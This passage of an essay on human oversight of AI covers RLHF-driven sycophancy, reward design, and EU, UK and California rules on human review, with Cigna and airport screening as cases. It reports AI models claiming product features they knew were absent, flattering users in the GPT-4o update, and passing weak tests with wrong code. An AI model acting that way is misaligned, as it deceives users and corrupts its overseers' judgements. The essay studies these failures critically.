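This is a fair defence of the reward model, since human reviewers often lack the source or the time to read it. It is less convincing for the language model, which could rarely have found the right answer no matter how training rewarded it. The experiment is still good evidence that people accept more errors from a model trained to satisfy a poorly informed judge, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is when both models have the facts.

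### A model that had the facts and misreported them

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that did have the relevant facts. An AI shopping assistant helped a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product, then compared its claims before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b, a small model.

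| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share of answers in which it admitted this fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The estimates suggest that it could still tell what was true but had become less likely to report it.

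Customers who rate an assistant right after a conversation don't yet know whether the product has the feature, so their ratings rewarded good news whether or not it was true. This was a severe test, and the change might be much smaller at a company that also rewarded accuracy. Another language model classified the assistant's claims, which adds some uncertainty, but classification errors are unlikely to explain changes this large.

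### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

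OpenAI published two accounts of GPT‑4o's sycophancy within about a week. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

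Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems.

Some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update because users had liked it, a decision it now calls wrong.

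The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences, the same kind of judgement that had helped to train the model. A user who enjoys flattery will reward it in training and again in the test. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but the testers were comparing the model with a written standard of how it should behave.

Shapira and colleagues suggest another reason users' ratings may be riskier than hired raters' ratings. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception will probably also prefer the answer that shares it, while an independent rater may know better. They call this a conjecture and haven't tested it. The GPT-4o case is consistent with it, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures that could separate their effects.

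OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give testers' impressions more weight and let some volunteers try certain models early. Whether this works depends on what OpenAI does the next time a few testers feel uneasy about a model that users like.

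Commercial models can still be sycophantic. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to make these judgements, so one model was used to assess another.

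### Helping raters find errors

Developers can give raters an AI assistant that checks the answers they rate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several versions of this with people checking facts. When the assistant showed its verdict with its reasoning and evidence, or with its confidence, raters relied on it too much and accepted its errors. This resembles the experiments in which an AI's explanations persuaded laypeople to accept wrong diagnoses.

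Showing raters two opposing arguments, or only search results, avoided this problem. But neither helped when the assistant was right, so raters may have ignored them. An organisation that tested such an aid only on the assistant's errors would think the aid was safe, even if it had no effect.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it. The paper also suggests combining separate ratings from people and AI systems, which helps most when their errors are not correlated.

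AI judges that replace human raters have other weaknesses. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told them they had preferred the one they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu instead pressured the models to abandon a choice, the typical model did so 91% of the time. Training wouldn't normally include challenges to the judge's choice, but an answer containing forceful claims that it is correct might have a similar effect.

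Raters can also judge an answer after seeing its consequences. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators of an AI adviser saw a simulation of the results of following its advice. A customer might learn, for example, that the recommended phone has no 5G after all. Models trained on these later judgements were more useful than those trained on immediate ones, and users remained satisfied. But the simulation has to be accurate, and the paper acknowledges that a simple one may not be enough when the results of advice unfold over many steps.

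### Rewards that software can check

When software can check answers, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues rewarded the question-answering model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards.

An automatic reward can still favor wrong answers if its check is weak. In the main programming experiment, the reward was based on two simple tests, and training produced wrong programs that were good at passing simple tests. A check on the final answer also ignores the explanation. The question-answering model trained with such a check often gave unconvincing arguments, which left evaluators unsure even about right answers. Software can't check most advice about relationships or legal strategy.

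Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the wrong answer's advantage. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested how well this preserves the model's other abilities. The correction requires software that can recognise a false belief and detect agreement with it, even when either is only implied.

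### Expert raters and more time

Better raters could make a large difference, because training amplifies small majorities. Suppose experts supply a fifth of the ratings in the earlier example and prefer the right answer 90% of the time, while everyone else still prefers the wrong one 60% of the time. The wrong answer then wins 50% of all comparisons (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%), so it no longer has an advantage.

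Evaluators in Wen's study accepted more errors after the model was trained, even though they had been carefully screened. The researchers hired 45 evaluators for question answering and 20 for programming, then kept 35 and 10 after a trial period, dismissing those who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. The study didn't compare people of different ability, so more expert evaluators might have caught more of the errors.

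Expert review also takes a lot of time. Wen's programmers spent about nine minutes on each program. The reward model based on chatbot votes was trained on 38,716 comparisons, which would take about 5,800 hours at nine minutes each. A developer could use experts only for the prompts on which ordinary raters disagree, but would then miss the mistakes that most ordinary raters share.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

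*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so training teaches models to sound confident. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but Liang's shopping assistant behaved in the way it describes. A developer could change the incentive by giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus three for a wrong one. Answering would then have a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model had more than a 75% chance of being right.

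This scoring rule needs someone or something to determine which answers are right, so it has the same limits as other checkable rewards. If developers leave the judgement to raters and ask them to favour cautious language, they may get vagueness instead. Liang and colleagues include phrases such as "may help" and "in some cases" among the ways models avoid a firm claim, and a reviewer can't tell from a sentence full of them which part to check. A stated probability would be more useful, because developers can test how well a model's probabilities are calibrated.

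## What the law requires of a human reviewer

An AI developer can mostly decide what its raters need to know and how long they spend on each answer, but organisations have less freedom when an AI output affects someone's job, loan or medical bills. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of many such systems and describes what the reviewer must be able to do. Data protection laws instead restrict decisions made without real human involvement, so an organisation can avoid the restrictions by adding a reviewer. Whether that reviewer has to check anything depends on how the law defines involvement.

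### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main provision, *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, makes the provider, the company that supplies the system, responsible for most of these duties. The provider must enable reviewers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override the output or stop the system. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

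Fargo's detectives and Allegheny County's screeners lacked some of these abilities. Awareness of automation bias probably protects less than the other abilities do, since physicians in Lahore who had been trained to use AI still accepted errors planted in its output.

The awareness duty is also hard to enforce, according to *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). A court can establish whether a provider displayed a warning, but not easily whether a reviewer was aware of the bias at a given time. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, the hospital, rather than the software company, sets its radiologists' workload.

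A separate provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets duties for the organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. The article doesn't define support or mention time for reviews. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

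Face recognition has extra rules. Nobody may act on a match from a remote identification system until two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate. Two officers who compare the same two photographs have the same evidence, so the second may add little. Another rule forbids police to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage. The Kentucky judge reached a similar conclusion in *Osorio*.

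None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stand-alone systems are those used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any level of competence, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm NautaDutilh.

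### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

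Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2018, a firm cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information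 and that its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

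That gap would have been as much of a problem for a reviewer at the bank. An employee who sees a score without knowing what went into it can't tell whether it rests on another person's unpaid bill. The ruling keeps the score subject to the law even when an employee is involved, but it doesn't require the bank to give that employee better evidence.

The judgment doesn't give a percentage that defines "strongly". In Allegheny County, staff investigated 66% of the cases labeled "mandatory", so a European court might well find that such a score did not determine the outcome. If they had investigated 98%, the court would probably find that it did. But the rate of agreement doesn't show whether a bank never looks at the files or examines every one and finds that the score is nearly always right.

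Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop this change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing article stays in force until the talks finish.

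### "Meaningful" involvement in the UK and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or do, but it lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. It also permits most solely automated decisions if the people affected can get information, challenge the result and have a person intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted.

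California's privacy regulator wrote a more specific test into its rules on automated decision-making. Its board approved the rules in July 2025, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and they took effect in January 2026. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

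| Rule | Understanding the output | Considering other evidence | Power to change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Not mentioned in Article 14 | Required |
| GDPR, under the 2018 guidelines | Competence required | Required | Required |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California | Required | Required | Required |

California's definition most closely matches the conditions under which reviewers caught errors in the earlier cases. A detective who mistakes a similarity score for a probability would fail its first condition, and a fraud examiner with only an averaged wage and an unanswered form might fail its second. A reviewer could still meet all three conditions and miss most errors, because none of the definitions sets a minimum catch rate.

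In California, though, human review is optional, and a firm with enough of it is exempt from the rules on automated decisions, as National Law Review explains. An earlier draft of the rules, which the privacy-software company Syrenis reproduces, would also have covered technology that only helps a person decide. Under the final version, a firm judges for itself whether its reviewers are involved enough, unless a regulator asks, and it saves money by concluding that they are.

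### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case

The doctors who reviewed claims for Cigna, a health insurer in the United States, were qualified and had full authority, but they reportedly spent almost no time on each case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, describes a system called PxDx that compared the diagnosis code on each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted a given test or treatment. Claims that didn't match went in batches to the doctors, who could sign the denials without opening a patient's file.

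Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, or about 100 hours in total. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months' full-time work for about 30 doctors.

A mismatch meant only that the diagnosis was not on Cigna's list for that procedure, but the letter to the patient presented it as a medical judgement that the procedure was unnecessary. The independent evidence was in the medical record, which nobody was required to open. The patient got a bill, often for a few hundred dollars, and the company expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the refusal of a $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer decided in his favour.

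Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software without AI, meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. The last point is fair, but a patient could still have to pay the bill. The investigation doesn't establish how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Many of the claims may have contained plain coding mistakes that a longer review would have confirmed.

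State legislators responded to concerns about denials of this kind. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only licensed professionals competent in the clinical question may issue denials based on medical necessity. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight writes in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that it requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

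Because the Arizona rule covers recommendations from any source, Cigna's argument that PxDx wasn't AI would be no defence. Signing a batch of unread denials would clearly break the rule. But the rule as Knight describes it sets no minimum review time, and it applies only to denials based on medical necessity. An insurer might avoid it by rejecting a claim for mismatched codes and calling that an administrative matter.

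### Does a required reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks laws like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he compared the oversight that 41 policies assign to reviewers with research on what people can do, and concluded that people mostly can't perform it. Requiring it anyway legitimises the system, because an agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision. The requirement also shifts responsibility for errors from the agency and the developer to that official.

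In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed largely on operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

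The AI Act leaves this problem largely unsolved. Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the Act doesn't settle whether the clinician, the developer or the hospital is responsible when the clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI.

Defenders of human review can reply that it does more than correct the software's average errors. A reviewer may have information about the case that the software lacks, as Allegheny County's screeners did when a father was in jail. A reviewer can also listen to objections, and the GDPR gives people affected by many automated decisions the right to state their view to a human and contest the result. Somebody also has to answer for the decision, which a program can't do.

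A law that only requires a reviewer doesn't secure these benefits. Knowledge of the case helps only if the reviewer has access to it. An appeal helps only those who make one, and if patients appealed 5% of Cigna's 300,000 denials, about 285,000 stood unexamined. Holding a reviewer accountable is fair only if the reviewer had the time and evidence to decide differently.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The public could examine and reject the plan. He doesn't propose removing people from decisions. His approach rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, since it can test the oversight and the reviewer usually can't. But it would also delay some useful systems, and a small council may not be able to afford the research.

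### How to test whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether the reviewer has been trained, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. Or researchers could watch reviewers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly.

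Checklists are easy to use, but Cigna's doctors might have passed one. They had medical training and the authority to approve a claim, and nothing in the reporting suggests that anyone forbade them to open a file. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that offer even less, pointing to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight to suitable people. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the firm explains its choices afterwards.

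Measuring performance costs more than using a checklist and requires people who can design such studies. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and a software update can make them obsolete. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding a performance test when the checklist gives no clear answer. Choosing the method by how much harm an error can do would make more sense, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong answer.

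The timing of the test matters too. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his experiments came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. A test on the first day of training would miss this decline, so Spatola recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure.

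Ordinary records can easily expose the worst cases. An average review time of 1.2 seconds shows that nobody read the files. Reviewers who average two minutes may still be reading them poorly. Knight observes that most health plans can prove that someone looked at a decision, but far fewer can reproduce the data and rules behind it. Without those, an auditor can't tell whether the reviewer should have objected.

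To estimate a catch rate, the auditor needs outputs known to be wrong. Planting them is much quicker than re-examining a random sample of past cases, because if the AI errs in 1% of cases, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten errors.

### Planted threats in airport baggage

For more than two decades, airports have tested screeners with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. Screeners don't know which scans contain one. If they flag the bag, they learn that the threat was artificial, and if they clear it, they learn what they missed. They then inspect the real bag as usual. Many countries require the practice, and airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

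It works reasonably well as a measuring instrument. Adrian Schwaninger, Franziska Hofer and Olive Wetter used it in *Adaptive Computer Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners* (2007) to show that screeners found more of the planted threats after training on a computer. Testing whether the planted images also help screeners find real bombs is much harder, because real bombs are so rare that nobody can count how many get through.

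There is good reason to expect some benefit from planted images, because they make threats less rare and give screeners immediate feedback, which they otherwise almost never get. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained American screeners missed more threats when threats were rare, as untrained people had in the earlier laboratory experiments.

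In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Robin Riz à Porta, Yanik Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a sample of the images, and about a third had visible flaws from the insertion or showed an implausible scene. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

Good scores on planted images also don't guarantee a secure checkpoint. In 2015 the press reported that undercover government testers had got mock weapons and explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although the airports were using threat image projection. The tests covered body scanners and searches as well as baggage, so they don't measure how well screeners read X-rays.

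### Planting errors in an AI review queue

An insurer could copy the method by adding altered recommendations to its doctors' queue, such as a denial for a patient whose record plainly supports the treatment. Software would intercept the planted case after the doctor's decision, so that no patient received a letter. This is easy where decisions wait in a queue and much harder where people act immediately, as in an emergency department. There the organisation would have to run separate drills, in which people know they are being tested.

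A single reviewer's catch rate takes a while to measure. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, it could be from about 39% to 81%. At two planted errors per reviewer per day, one reviewer would take 50 working days to see 100, while a team of ten would reach that number in a week. A regulator could therefore judge a department's oversight fairly quickly, but a manager shouldn't discipline an employee over a few misses.

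Planting enough errors might also make reviewers more alert. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. Adding 1,000 planted errors would raise the share of wrong outputs from 1% to 10%. In Wolfe's original laboratory study, people missed 30% of targets at the lower rate and 16% at the higher. If reviewers improved as much, they would catch 14 more of the 100 real errors, but they would have to review 10% more cases.

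But reviewers who expect more errors will probably also reject more correct outputs. With 9,900 correct outputs, a rise of only 0.14 percentage points in the false override rate would add 14 errors and cancel the gain. The organisation therefore has to check a sample of overrides against the truth as well as count misses. With both rates, it can work out whether the review improves on the AI alone. The other standard used in the heart-sound study is whether reviewers do at least as well with the AI as without it. To test that, the organisation would need a sample of cases that reviewers judge unaided.

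The choice of errors to plant matters most. If the insurer's staff invent obvious mistakes, the catch rate will be misleadingly high. It is better to use errors that the system made earlier and that an appeal or audit uncovered, though these leave out any kind of error that nobody has discovered yet. The reviewer must also see the same evidence as in an ordinary case. If the planted file contains the payroll record or the hospital notes and the usual file doesn't, the test won't show how well the reviewer catches errors in ordinary cases.
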